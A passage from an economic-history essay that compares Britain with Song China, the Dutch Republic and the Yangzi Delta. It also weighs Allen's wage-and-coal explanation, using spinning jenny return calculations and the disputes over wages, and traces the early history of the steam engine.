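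Broadberry and Zhai find some support in counts of famous scientists, which rose much faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century. But different scholars compiled the two lists, so only the growth rates are comparable, and fame is a poor measure of useful work. Lin's answer also depends on how much science contributed to the early machines, which historians dispute. Edwards (2013) takes a related view in *Economic Revolution*, arguing that Song China began an economic revolution nearly a thousand years before England, but that this revolution was not based on science and raised output per head only slowly.

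Song China had coke-smelted iron, printing and powered spinning, but these did not lead to sustained growth. This weakens any explanation of the Industrial Revolution that treats an invention as enough to cause it.

### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic is a harder case because it closely resembled eighteenth-century England. The historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude called it the first modern economy. Dutch crews gutted, salted and barrelled herring at sea. Shipbuilders designed a cargo vessel, the fluitschip, with as much hold space as shallow waters and shipping tolls allowed. Windmills drained farmland, peat provided cheap heat, and the United East India Company, founded in 1602, gave merchants more capital for long voyages.

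Goldstone uses detailed accounts for Holland, the richest Dutch province, to show that output per head rose by about 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, while the population grew by 37 percent. Output per head therefore grew by roughly 0.9 percent a year, faster than in Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century. An observer in 1590 could reasonably have concluded that Holland had escaped the Malthusian trap.

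Then output per head stopped rising. Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but only because the population grew. Over the next century it never rose more than 2 percent above its 1640s level. In the first years of the nineteenth century, output per head was 4.4 percent higher than in the 1590s, and it would have been lower if the population had not shrunk. Between 1720 and 1800, productivity grew at an eighth of its rate during the boom.

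Goldstone attributes the Dutch slowdown to a cluster of improvements running its course. In the shift towards trade and services, for example, services rose from 48 to 65 percent of Holland's output between the 1540s and the 1560s but gained nothing after that. Broadberry and Zhai emphasise foreign rivals. From the mid-seventeenth century, Britain and France used mercantilist policies to protect their own trade, and by 1780 both had larger merchant fleets than the Dutch. Wars and French conquest then damaged Amsterdam as a financial centre. The two explanations complement each other, since an economy that had stopped finding new techniques depended heavily on keeping its share of trade.

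Energy probably mattered as well. The Dutch had an enormous need for pumping, but they used windmills for it, and they dug their peat from bogs rather than deep mines. They had no equivalent of the flooded coal mine, where even a wasteful steam engine could pay for itself. This supports Devereaux's emphasis on the exact combination of coal and pumping.

Explanations based on finance, trade or high wages alone do not fit the Dutch experience well. Goldstone also reports that unskilled workers in Hamburg generally earned more than those in London or Amsterdam between 1650 and 1800, but Hamburg did not lead industrialization either. High wages were common in successful ports, and they may have mattered for invention only where fuel was also cheap.

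### Was England in 1750 another Holland?

Goldstone thinks England was on the same path until the late eighteenth century. Its gains from 1650 to 1700 came from a boom in lighter woollen cloth while the population shrank slightly, and growth slowed once the population began to rise again. Broadberry's team estimates that growth in output per head sped up again after 1750, but Goldstone doubts the team's figures for farming, which show farm output per head rising between 1750 and 1800. Clark, Allen and the economic historians Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci all find that it fell by 25 to 35 percent.

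Much of the difference comes from livestock, which eighteenth-century farm accounts recorded badly. The higher estimates imply that the average person in Britain had about 84 pounds of meat a year around 1800, slightly more than the beef and pork the average person in China ate in 2018. Records of soldiers and prisoners also suggest that people born late in the century grew up to be shorter than those born earlier. Goldstone calculates that if farm output per head fell by a quarter, Britain's growth in total output per head from the 1750s to the 1800s drops from 0.39 to 0.20 percent a year.

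That is close to England's average since the Middle Ages, and Goldstone concludes that nothing new had happened before the 1780s at the earliest. That conclusion is too strong, because population growth as fast as Britain's after 1750 would once have pushed incomes down. Goldstone argues more convincingly that nobody in 1750 could have told from income figures that Britain would escape Holland's fate.

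### The Lower Yangzi and the Great Divergence

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz asked why England had not developed like the Yangzi Delta, the region around the lower Yangzi River. Pomeranz argued that the Delta was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. It had large markets, skilled textile workers and fertile farms, and it faced the same shortage of land for food, fuel and fibre. In this account, Britain escaped the shortage because it had accessible coal and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have needed land at home. Pomeranz called this extra land "ghost acres". China had plenty of coal, but most of it lay in the north, far from the Delta.

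Comparing the Yangzi Delta with Britain is fairer than comparing all of China with a small European country. In 1700 China had about 138 million people and the Netherlands 1.9 million. The Delta alone had 20 to 30 million, so even comparing it with Britain puts China at a disadvantage.

Broadberry, Guan and Li tested the claim by estimating China's output much as Broadberry's team had done for England. They used tax records, official histories and local gazetteers, a kind of regional encyclopedia, and projected output back from an 1840 benchmark. Another study had found that income per head in the Delta in the 1820s was about half the Dutch level and 75 percent above the Chinese average, so they assumed that China's richest region had always been that far above the average.

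Later work has checked that assumption. Using regional data on land, yields and towns, Broadberry and Guan put the Delta 64 to 67 percent above the average in three of four benchmark years and 52 percent above it in the late Ming period. Broadberry and Zhai use a separate series built from local Delta sources. In all three studies, the Delta falls decisively behind the leading European economy only from about 1700. Pomeranz has since accepted a date between 1700 and 1750.

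The table above shows that output per head fell by about 30 percent in China between 1700 and 1750, while it rose by about 10 percent in Britain. So at first most of the divergence came from China's decline, which had little to do with British machines. China's population nearly doubled in those fifty years, and new farmland and better yields could not keep up. Broadberry and Zhai cite evidence that the share of Chinese men in agriculture stayed roughly constant from 1734 to 1898, while English workers had been moving into industry since the seventeenth century.

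These estimates are less solid than the agreement on 1700 suggests. The economic historian Peter Solar noticed that they put government at 35 percent of the economy in the early fifteenth century. His paper *China's GDP* lowered the estimates of output per head by up to a third, mainly for the Ming period, and suggested that the divergence might date from the sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues corrected the government figures, which lowered their Ming estimates by 14 percent on average, but kept their date for the divergence. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Solar 2021) then argued that the date still depends on which population figures one uses, and recommended considerable scepticism.

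The high point in 1700 is especially sensitive to the population estimate. If China had a fifth more people that year than the series assumes, output per head falls from 172 to about 145, and the later decline looks much milder. Broadberry and colleagues reply that other historians' population figures for the period are close to theirs.

Their estimates also provide little evidence about industry. Because the researchers lacked direct records, they assumed that textile output grew in line with population and food processing in line with farming. Textile output per head therefore stays constant in their series, even if it changed in reality. The estimates mostly reflect land and grain, which is reasonable for an economy that was two-thirds agricultural, but they cannot rule out progress in workshops.

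If the date of 1700 is roughly right, coal and American land cannot have started the divergence as Pomeranz first proposed, because the Delta was already falling behind before steam power or American cotton mattered much to Britain. Coal and American land could still explain why Britain avoided a similar decline. Britain's population also began to grow quickly in the eighteenth century, and Goldstone thinks that without industrialisation British incomes might have declined as China's had. O'Brien keeps coal and overseas trade in the explanation but adds two older advantages: unusually productive farming, which released workers for industry, and a navy on which the English state had spent heavily.

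### Europe's political fragmentation

Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, traces the Industrial Revolution to a much earlier cause. *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that the Roman Empire benefited Europe most by falling and never returning. Power in medieval Europe was split among kings, nobles, bishops and self-governing towns. Rulers who needed money for wars had to bargain with those who had it, and a thinker or merchant in trouble with one ruler could move to another. China, by contrast, was repeatedly reunified. Scheidel attributes much of the difference to geography, especially China's long frontier with the steppe, where the threat from mounted armies favoured large states.

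European exploration is the usual example of how rivalry between states helped Europe. Portugal turned Columbus down, but Spain backed him. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese ruler could continue them. The argument also fits Lin's claim that ideological unity held back Chinese science.

The main weakness of the argument that political fragmentation helped Europe industrialise is timing. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, about 1,300 years before the Industrial Revolution. The fragmentation that followed may have made industrialisation more likely over the long run, but something else has to explain why it came in the eighteenth century. India was also politically divided for long periods, and the Song shared what is now China with rival states, without industrialising. Competition between states could also be harmful. Larger neighbours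 fought the Dutch and shut them out of markets.

### Clans and corporations

In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini attribute the difference between China and Europe to how people cooperated. They argue that around the year 1000, families in both places needed help that weak states did not provide, such as protection, schooling and support in hard times. In China, people increasingly turned to clans, whose members claimed a common ancestor. In Europe, the Church had weakened large kin groups, partly by forbidding marriage between cousins. Europeans instead formed corporations, which were associations of unrelated people who agreed to common rules, such as guilds, universities, monasteries and self-governing towns.

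Members of a Chinese clan could rely on loyalty and reputation within the family, while strangers who formed an organization needed written rules, ways of choosing leaders and courts to settle disputes. Greif and colleagues argue that Europeans who had learned to run such organizations later found it easier to build parliaments, companies and scientific societies. A clan could pay for a gifted boy's education, but the surest reward was a government post, which helped the clan and did little for technology.

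This theory also does not easily explain the date. Italy had universities, guilds and self-governing towns by the twelfth century, and the Dutch had local water boards and a great trading company, yet neither industrialised first. Goldstone lists corporate organisation among the European features that scholars have credited with raising incomes steadily before 1800, but finds no such rise in the leading economies. Greif and colleagues can answer that corporations improved knowledge and government long before they raised incomes, and Goldstone agrees that Europe made important advances in both. But corporations also protected their members against competition. Broadberry and Zhai think English clothmaking became more productive after the Black Death partly because producers moved to the countryside, where the town guilds could not control them.

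### What so few cases can show

If a society had a condition and did not industrialise, that is good evidence that the condition was not enough on its own, but it may still have mattered elsewhere. Coke smelting did little for Song China, for example, but may have been essential in Britain alongside steam engines and canals. To learn which conditions were necessary, historians would need to compare several societies that industrialised independently. Britain is the only one, because every later country could copy or buy British machines.

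The failure of Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic to industrialise is only weak evidence about how likely success was. If each had had a one-in-three chance, all three would still have failed about 30 percent of the time. With the same chance, all seven societies on Goldstone's list would have failed about 6 percent of the time. Their failure is some evidence that any one efflorescence was unlikely to lead to industrialisation, but it is weaker because Goldstone chose the examples knowing that their growth had stopped.

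The cases were also not independent, because societies borrowed techniques from one another. British potters imitated Chinese porcelain, and British cotton printers drew on methods from India and the Ottoman Empire. Each later society started with more knowledge than the one before, so Rome's failure to industrialize is weaker evidence about the chances of a society in 1700 than Holland's is.

Britain also industrialized before anyone could see whether the Dutch Republic or the Yangzi Delta would do so on their own. Dutch incomes had been flat for about two centuries when British machines began to spread, and incomes in the Yangzi Delta had been falling for about a century. Either economy might have continued that way, or industrialized independently a few centuries later.

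## Price records: were machines worth building only in Britain?

Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, argues that Britain industrialised first because it had both expensive labour and cheap fuel. The Dutch Republic also had high wages, but it had no coalfields to match Newcastle's. Whether a machine is profitable depends on factor prices (the prices of labour, capital, land and energy). In Allen's account, the new machines made money at British prices and lost it elsewhere, so it was worth spending years developing them only in Britain.

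### From trade to machines

The argument starts with trade. England sold light woollen cloth across Europe in the seventeenth century and built up a protected colonial trade in the eighteenth. By 1800 London had grown to a million people, and the share of England's population living in towns had risen from 7 percent in 1500 to 29 percent. Employers had to compete for workers, which kept wages high.

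London also needed fuel. In the fifteenth century wood and coal cost about the same per unit of heat, and most people avoided coal because its sulphur stank. As the city grew, its firewood and charcoal came from further away and cost more. By 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. Builders began to put up houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys suited to burning coal, as Allen explains on VoxEU, and mines in the north-east shipped coal down the coast.

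To compare wages across the world, Allen priced a bare-bones budget. It gives a man 1,940 calories a day, mostly from oats or whatever grain was cheapest locally, with a little meat, cloth, soap and fuel. A family needs three of these budgets plus 5 percent for rent. In the eighteenth century, a labourer working full time in Florence, Vienna, Delhi or Beijing earned roughly enough to cover this. A labourer in London or Amsterdam earned about four times as much and spent the difference on bread, beef and beer. Real wages in the European cities had been similar at the end of the fifteenth century.

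Whether a machine is worth building depends on wages relative to the cost of capital. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) estimates that cost from the prices of labour, iron, bricks and wood, the interest rate, and an allowance for wear. The ratio of wages to capital costs was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, but by the eighteenth century it was up to two and a half times higher in England.

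Energy prices varied even within Britain. In the early 1700s, Newcastle, on the coalfield, had the cheapest energy of the six cities compared. Beijing had the most expensive, with Paris close behind. London and Amsterdam were in the middle, with almost the same prices, because shipping coal from Newcastle to either city cost about the same. Coal cut English glassmakers' fuel costs to a sixth of the French level, although the director of the French glassworks at Saint-Gobain doubted that they could compete while their workers ate so much meat.

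### The spinning jenny as an investment

Allen tests the argument on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, developed it in the 1760s. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories, even though the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted copies of it.

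Allen treats the jenny as a purchase by a woman who spins at home, and looks for the rate of return r that solves

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to n

J is the price of the jenny, w the daily wage, ΔL the number of days of labour saved each year, m the yearly cost of maintenance and n the life of the machine in years. The labour saved is

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Here Y is the number of days she spins each year, D is the fraction of a full day she spends spinning, and P is her hourly output on the jenny relative to the wheel. In the central case she spins on 250 days a year for 40 percent of a full day, which adds up to 100 full days. The jenny triples her hourly output, so she can make the same yarn in a third of the time and save 67 full days a year. The machine lasts ten years, and maintenance costs a tenth of its price each year.

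| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | 6.25 | 9 |
| Price of a jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Labour saved per year | 417 | 600 |
| Maintenance per year | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving per year | 333 | 320 |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

An English spinner recovered the price of a spinning jenny in two and a half years, while a French spinner needed almost nine of the ten years the machine lasted. Other investments at the time returned about 15 percent, so the jenny was well worth buying in England but a poor investment in France. Allen's estimate of the return in India is −5.2 percent, but it is much less reliable because he had no Indian figures for the price of a jenny or for women's wages and had to estimate both.

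Several of the European inputs are also guesses. The only surviving prices are for large workshop jennies, and Allen halves them to estimate the price of a cottage model. His figures for maintenance and lifespan draw on a similar machine that Indian villagers used in the 1950s. Varying the assumed hours and gain in output gives returns of 12 to 59 percent in England and −22 to 15 percent in France, though England stays well ahead.

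The same calculations show why someone might have paid to develop the jenny. Allen thinks Hargreaves's work cost no more than £500. If money could earn 15 percent elsewhere, each English jenny was worth about £3.50 more than it cost, so the gains from about 145 of them would have covered the development. In France no number of jennies would have covered it. Hargreaves failed to enforce a patent and collected little of this gain, but a backer in the 1760s could not have known that would happen.

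### Why the French return was so low

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that Allen's spinner behaves oddly. She buys an expensive machine, makes no more yarn than before, and uses the machine for the equivalent of only 33 full days a year. They assume instead that she works as long as before and sells three times as much yarn, which raises the return to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France. The French return is below 15 percent in only one of nine combinations of hours and output gains.

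Their version assumes that merchants keep paying the old rate per pound of yarn. That is reasonable for the first few buyers of the machine, but cheaper yarn would soon bring the rate down, as happened in England. The true French return probably lay between the two estimates. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, reports that a revised model in 2011 gave much the same results.

The table also shows that wages account for less than half of the gap in returns between the countries. At the exchange rate of the time, English spinners earned 39 percent more than French ones, but a French jenny cost 67 percent more than an English one. Allen's formula gives a return of about 22 percent with French wages and the English machine price, enough to make the jenny worth buying, and just under 15 percent with English wages and the French machine price. If French jennies were expensive because few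 people could make them well, the difference in prices partly reflects a shortage of mechanics.

The price argument explains larger projects better. The Roots of Progress' *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* reports Allen's estimate that a mill of the kind Richard Arkwright built returned 40 percent a year in Britain and 9 percent in France. Better machines later raised the French return to 34 percent, and mills spread there after 1815. In the 1780s the French state also backed an ironworks at Le Creusot that smelted with coke (purified coal). The ironworks had modern furnaces and experienced English advisers, but it could not make cheap iron because coal, unlike charcoal, was expensive in France. New owners made the ironworks succeed in the 1830s, when charcoal cost more and furnaces wasted less fuel. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the delay, because the French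 already had the knowledge in the 1780s.

### Would the jenny have paid a century earlier?

The comparison explains why Britain industrialized before France, but to explain the date, Allen must also show that British prices changed over time. *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen 2013) argues that women's wages rose around 1700, making spinning machinery far more profitable than before.

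The same formula gives the following returns for earlier years, using Allen's wage figures for full-time spinners and holding the jenny's price at 840 pence.

| Year | Full-time daily wage (pence) | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| 1615 | 2.67 | 2% |
| 1687 | 3.8 | 15% |
| 1700 | 6 | 36% |
| 1750 | 8 | 53% |

Holding the jenny's price fixed understates the early returns, because the men who would have built it earned less in the seventeenth century. Roughly adjusting for this raises the return to about 12 percent in 1615 and just over 20 percent in 1687. At these wages, an inventor in 1615 could not have recovered the cost of developing the jenny, and one in the 1680s would have had a thin margin.

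But the return in 1700 was already almost as high as the 38 percent that Allen thinks explains the jenny's success, and Hargreaves didn't begin until more than sixty years later. The growth of the cotton industry explains part of the delay, because an invention earns more in a bigger market. Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the 1750s and 18 million in 1786. However, the wool industry was much larger and needed spinners throughout. Some inventors did respond before Hargreaves. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt are said to have spent at least £50,000 on a different spinning machine, which failed in the 1740s. So prices may explain why nobody developed a successful jenny before the late seventeenth century, but most of the eighteenth-century delay has to be explained by the difficulty of the work and by luck.

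### What builders and spinners really earned

Allen's London wages come mostly from the building trades. *Real contracts and mistaken wages* (Stephenson, 2016) re-examines the construction sites behind the figures and finds that contractors had become common there in the seventeenth century. *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets* (Stephenson, 2017) explains that the records earlier historians used were bills for building services, and that the contractors paid their men less than they charged. The Roots of Progress puts the difference at 20 to 30 percent. *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* (Stephenson, 2018) adds that the "labourers" in the series were semi-skilled, and that many unskilled men earned little more than half the accepted figure.

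A cut of 20 to 30 percent would lower London's wage from four times bare subsistence to about three, still far above the wage in Florence or Beijing. Halving the wage would leave it at about twice subsistence. The gap might shrink less if bills have also inflated the figures for other cities.

London wages were also a poor guide to wages in the places where inventors built the machines. After the historian Jane Humphries objected that the bare-bones budget contained too little food, Allen recalculated it with more calories. By the new budget, building labourers between 1700 and 1760 earned three times subsistence in London, twice in the rest of southern England and one and a half times in the north. Hargreaves lived in Lancashire, in the low-wage north. Neither these figures nor Stephenson's work directly affects the jenny calculation, though, because it uses spinners' wages.

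Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, challenge those too. They collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' pay from account books, workhouses, charity schemes and contemporary reports. Allen's figures rest on the common claim that a woman could spin a pound of fibre a day. The cashbook of Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer, shows that the 69 spinners he paid in 1758 and 1759 spun an average of 3.4 pounds a week. Most spinners in the collection earned 3 or 4 pence a day, against the 8 pence that Allen gives for 1750. Pay in the account books is also about a third lower than in the reports by writers and travellers that earlier historians relied on, after adjusting for fibre, date and type of worker.

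Humphries and Schneider find no jump in wages before the jenny. Pay rose slowly, by about 0.3 percent a year. Merchants who needed more yarn could look further afield, as Griggs did when he drew on about 400 people in 22 parishes, or buy it from workhouses. In Suffolk, the yarn makers met once a year to set the rate. Humphries and Schneider suggest that inventors may have wanted to raise output, make yarn more even, and use the cheap labour of women and children.

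Allen replies that most spinners earned little because they worked only part of the day. The jenny calculation already allows for this by taking 40 percent of a full-time wage of 8 pence, or 3.2 pence, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider find after 1730. Many of their spinners were also pupils or women on poor relief, who were unlikely to be fast. On this view, cheap female labour cannot have encouraged the jenny, because the jenny saved women's labour and lower wages reduced the value of that saving.

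Neither side knows how many hours the women worked. Humphries and Schneider point out that married spinners in their records made at most about 25 percent less yarn than single ones, which would be surprising if most wives spun part time. In a later response, they note that Allen dropped an earlier wage estimate of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s, which had made wages seem to peak just as the machines appeared.

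This argument matters less than it seems for whether the jenny was profitable in Britain. Allen's formula uses the daily wage and the fraction of a day worked only as a product, which is what a spinner earned on an average day, 2.5 pence in the central case. Humphries and Schneider's averages for the 1750s and 1760s are 3.7 and 3.2 pence, so the jenny would have been even more profitable on their figures.

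But their averages for the ten decades of the seventeenth century also come to about 2.5 pence. If that is right, the jenny would have returned 38 percent then too, and wages don't explain why it wasn't invented until the 1760s. Allen answers that their samples before 1730 are far too small, and they do have only 100 observations for the entire century. However, Allen's own figures for those years come from a handful of documents, several of them pamphlets written to promote one branch of the cloth trade. The argument about timing depends mainly on seventeenth-century wages, for which the evidence is weakest.

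### Dear workers or better workers?

British wages could have been high without labour costing more for the same work. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue that British workers were more productive than French ones, partly because they ate better. An employer who pays a third more for someone who does a third more work has no extra reason to buy a machine. The agricultural writer Arthur Young remarked at the time that labour is "generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest".

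In this view, high wages were a symptom of a better-fed and better-trained workforce, which could also build, repair and improve new machines. Kelly and colleagues point to Witney in Oxfordshire, a low-wage town far from coal that had adopted jennies and flying shuttles by 1807. By then the machines had improved for forty years, so Witney is better evidence of how they spread than of why they were invented. Many other inventions of the period, such as gas lighting, the marine chronometer and chlorine bleaching, are hard to describe as labour-saving.

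Silk also fits Allen's argument poorly. He cites the water-powered silk mill that the Lombe brothers built in Derby between 1715 and 1719 as a response to expensive English labour. But a critic quoted by The Roots of Progress points out that the Lombes had copied it from Italy, where silk makers had mechanised the work before 1700. Italian labourers were among the worst paid in Allen's own comparisons.

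The jenny still pays better in England even if English workers were better, because a spinner who is a third faster on both the wheel and the jenny gets a third more out of the same machine. The reason is then the quality of labour rather than its scarcity. Britain had both high wages and skilled workers, so national averages cannot separate the two explanations, and comparisons between English counties are more useful.

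### Coal and the limits of land

Coal may have mattered less for its price than for easing the economy's dependence on land. The historian E. A. Wrigley distinguished organic economies from mineral ones. In an organic economy, nearly everything, including food, cloth, firewood and fodder, has to grow on a fixed area of land. A mineral economy draws instead on a stock of energy that plants stored over millions of years.

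In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley worked out how much woodland England would have needed to replace coal. An acre of managed woodland yields about two tons of dry wood a year, which give as much heat as one ton of coal. Replacing the coal burned in 1750 would have taken about 4 million acres, or 13 percent of England. The area needed rose to 11 million acres by 1800, about a third of the country, and to 48 million by 1850, one and a half times the country's area.

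In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), Clark and David Jacks doubt that coal was so important. They compiled the prices of coal and firewood and the rents mine owners paid to landlords. They conclude that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, that improvements in mining contributed little, and that output could have expanded in the same way at any time before 1760. The rents were also tiny compared with national income. If possessing coal had been a great advantage, they reason, landlords should have been able to charge more for it.

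The rents are weaker evidence than the prices. Where coal is abundant, a landlord who asks too much loses the mine to a neighbour, so rents stay low however badly the country would suffer without any coal. Wrigley's acres overstate Britain's need for coal, since that much land would have been necessary only if people had burned just as much fuel at any price and grown all of it at home. They could have used less, imported timber, or moved some industries abroad. Britain could have managed without coal in 1750, though it would have been poorer, but by 1850 it could not have had anything like the same iron industry or the same number of steam engines.

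This makes coal more important for sustaining growth than for starting it. That fits the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that land's importance in production fell by almost half between the eighteenth century and 1860. It also fits Clark and Jacks's argument that if miners could have dug far more coal well before 1760, the supply of coal did not determine when the Industrial Revolution began.

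### How much of the timing prices explain

The price argument is strongest for the steam engine, because it doesn't rely on the disputed wage figures. Newcomen's early model wasted so much fuel that it was profitable only where coal was almost free. It also needed deep, wet coal mines, which existed only because London had been buying coal in bulk since the late sixteenth century. So a Newcomen engine would have had few customers in 1500, even if someone had known how to build one.

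Spinning machines may first have become profitable around 1700 or well before 1600, depending on whose wage estimates are right. Even on Allen's figures, they would have been profitable two generations before the jenny was invented. Allen also accepts that high wages were not enough, because English workers were well paid after the Black Death and no machines followed. By the eighteenth century, far more people could read and do arithmetic. The share of English adults who could sign their names rose from 6 percent in 1500 to 53 percent in 1800. Scientists had also discovered that the atmosphere has weight, the principle behind Newcomen's engine.

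British prices were also necessary only until the machines improved. Engineers cut a pumping engine's coal use per horsepower-hour from 44 pounds in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847, after which the engine could be profitable almost anywhere. Spinning mills became profitable in France within about fifty years of the first British ones, and in India by the middle of the nineteenth century. Without British prices, another country would have had to fund the early, wasteful versions at a loss, as the French state sometimes did with other machines, or wait until its own wages rose or its wood ran short.

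## Histories of inventions: could steam and mechanical spinning have come sooner?

Prices can explain why people would want a machine, but someone also had to be able to build it. Histories of individual inventions show what each one required, and so roughly how early it could have appeared. A device made of wood and string could have been built in the Middle Ages, but an engine that depends on a discovery made in 1644 could not, whatever the price of fuel.

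### Steam before the steam engine

Air and steam expand when heated and shrink when cooled, so a heated vessel can push water out and a cooling one can suck water in. The historian Anton Howes, in *The origins of the steam engine*, traces knowledge of both effects to an experiment by Philo of Byzantium in the third century BC. Hero of Alexandria put them to use in the first century AD. In one of his devices, a fire on a hollow altar heated the air inside the altar, the air drove water into a hanging bucket, and the weight of the bucket pulled open the doors of a temple.

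Hero's best-known device, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes through bent nozzles, often comes up in arguments that the Romans wasted a chance to industrialise. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?* (2022), Howes shows that Europeans did use a simpler steam device for practical work. From the fifteenth to the seventeenth century, craftsmen directed steam from a narrow spout at a lamp flame to make a blowtorch for fine metalwork and bending glass. Leonardo da Vinci and the Ottoman engineer Taqi ad-Din both proposed turning roasting spits with a steam jet.

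These jets were probably too weak for heavy work. Commenting on the essay, Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress cited an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force, as Hero's ball. Howes replied that the estimate covers only the ball, but that he suspected a jet aimed at a wheel would also have produced very little torque.

In 1606 the Spanish engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz patented a machine that used steam under pressure to push water up and out of mines. But high pressure needs strong boilers and pipes, which metalworkers still struggled to make ninety years later.

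### The weight of the air

A different limit applied to suction, which could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Giovanni Battista Baliani ran into this limit in 1630, when a large copper siphon he had built would not work. He asked Galileo why, and Galileo's answer led to a series of experiments. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli and Vincenzo Viviani filled tubes with mercury, which is much denser than water, and stood them upside down in a dish. The mercury always dropped to the same height, however much empty space that left at the top. Torricelli concluded that the atmosphere has weight and pushes liquid up a tube until the two weights balance.

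Otto von Guericke, in Germany, then showed how strongly the atmosphere pushes. He pumped the air out from under a piston, and by 1672 had used the atmosphere's pressure on the piston to lift 1,200 kilograms. The air pump was slow, so other scientists looked for a quicker way to make a vacuum. They exploded gunpowder under a piston to drive out the air, but the residue clogged the cylinder after a few strokes. Denis Papin, a French scientist, found that steam could replace the gunpowder, since it leaves a partial vacuum when it cools back into water.

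### How Newcomen's engine worked

Thomas Newcomen, from Dartmouth in Devon, built the first successful engine of this kind in 1712. A piston moved up and down in a vertical cylinder and hung from one end of a rocking beam. The other end of the beam worked a pump in the mine. Each stroke had four steps:

1. Weights on the pump end pulled that end of the beam down, which raised the piston, and steam from a boiler filled the cylinder.
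2. A jet of cold water condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum.
3. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the pump end rose and lifted water.
4. Fresh steam entered the cylinder and ended the vacuum, and the weights pulled the pump end down again.

If the vacuum were perfect, the atmosphere would press on a piston half a metre across with the weight of about two tonnes. Newcomen's vacuum was only partial, but a wider cylinder could make up for that. The steam only had to fill the cylinder, so the boiler did not need to hold high pressure, and Newcomen could get a large force out of weak metalwork.

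Thomas Savery's steam engine, patented in 1698, had no piston. It condensed steam in a vessel to suck water up, then let in high-pressure steam to push the water higher. Suction worked only up to about 30 feet, so the engine had to sit deep in the mine, and the strength of the boiler and pipes limited how much higher the steam could push the water. Savery called it "the miner's friend", but Howes thinks it probably never drained a mine. It was cheap, though, and people used it to pump water for gardens, large houses and waterwheels. The engineer William Blakey was still installing Savery engines around Europe in the 1780s.

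### Did the steam engine need science?

Allen treats the steam engine as an application of seventeenth-century science, because Newcomen's cylinder closely resembles Guericke's apparatus. Howes used to agree but now doubts that the science was necessary. Savery used no pistons, and he condensed steam more successfully than Papin, who had to ask him how it worked. In 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's experiment, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain that used both expansion and suction. The sun heated copper vessels by day and drove water out of them, and at night the cooling vessels drew more water in. De Caus believed that nature abhors a vacuum, and he didn't need the idea of air pressure to design the fountain.

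De Caus's fountain is weaker evidence for Howes's view than it first seems, because it depended largely on trapped air, which shrinks by only about 15 percent when it cools from 60°C to 10°C. Condensing steam shrinks to less than a thousandth of its volume in seconds. Better evidence comes from the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff, who was trying to raise water near London in the late 1630s, apparently with condensing steam, though the full details are lost. In 1653 the French priest Jean François published a description of what seems to be the same device. So engineers could probably have built something like Savery's pump without Torricelli's work.

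The case that science mattered is stronger for Newcomen's piston. Howes thinks a tinkerer could have reached it by improving a Savery pump, but nobody is known to have done so. Guericke's experiments showed that the atmosphere could lift more than a tonne, which gave an inventor good reason to persist with a leaky cylinder. Newcomen may also have read Papin's 1687 book in English. A friend recalled that Newcomen first cooled the cylinder from outside with a jacket of cold water. Then some solder melted, water leaked in and the steam condensed almost at once. If the story is true, Newcomen discovered the cold-water jet, a crucial part of the engine, by accident.

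The science behind the steam engine came from Italy, Germany and France, and Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, calls Britain a very unlikely place for its invention. Allen explains the invention by the demand from British coal mines. Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, likewise stresses that the first customers were in mining rather than weaving.

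Watt's engine depended more on metalworking. Newcomen's engine wasted fuel because each jet of cold water chilled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. His engine needed a close fit between piston and cylinder, and it became practical only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a machine for boring accurate cylinders in the mid-1770s. Watt was an instrument maker by trade, and *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) places him in a century when craftsmen and university scholars had begun to exchange ideas much more than before.

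### Inventions that seem to have needed nothing new

John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, by contrast, took no new science or materials. A shuttle carries the crosswise thread through the lengthwise threads on a loom, and weavers had always passed it from one hand to the other. Kay put a box on each side to catch the shuttle and added a string with a handle to jerk it across quickly. The inventor Bennet Woodcroft remarked that "millions of skilled workmen" had woven cloth for more than five thousand years without finding a way to speed up the work.

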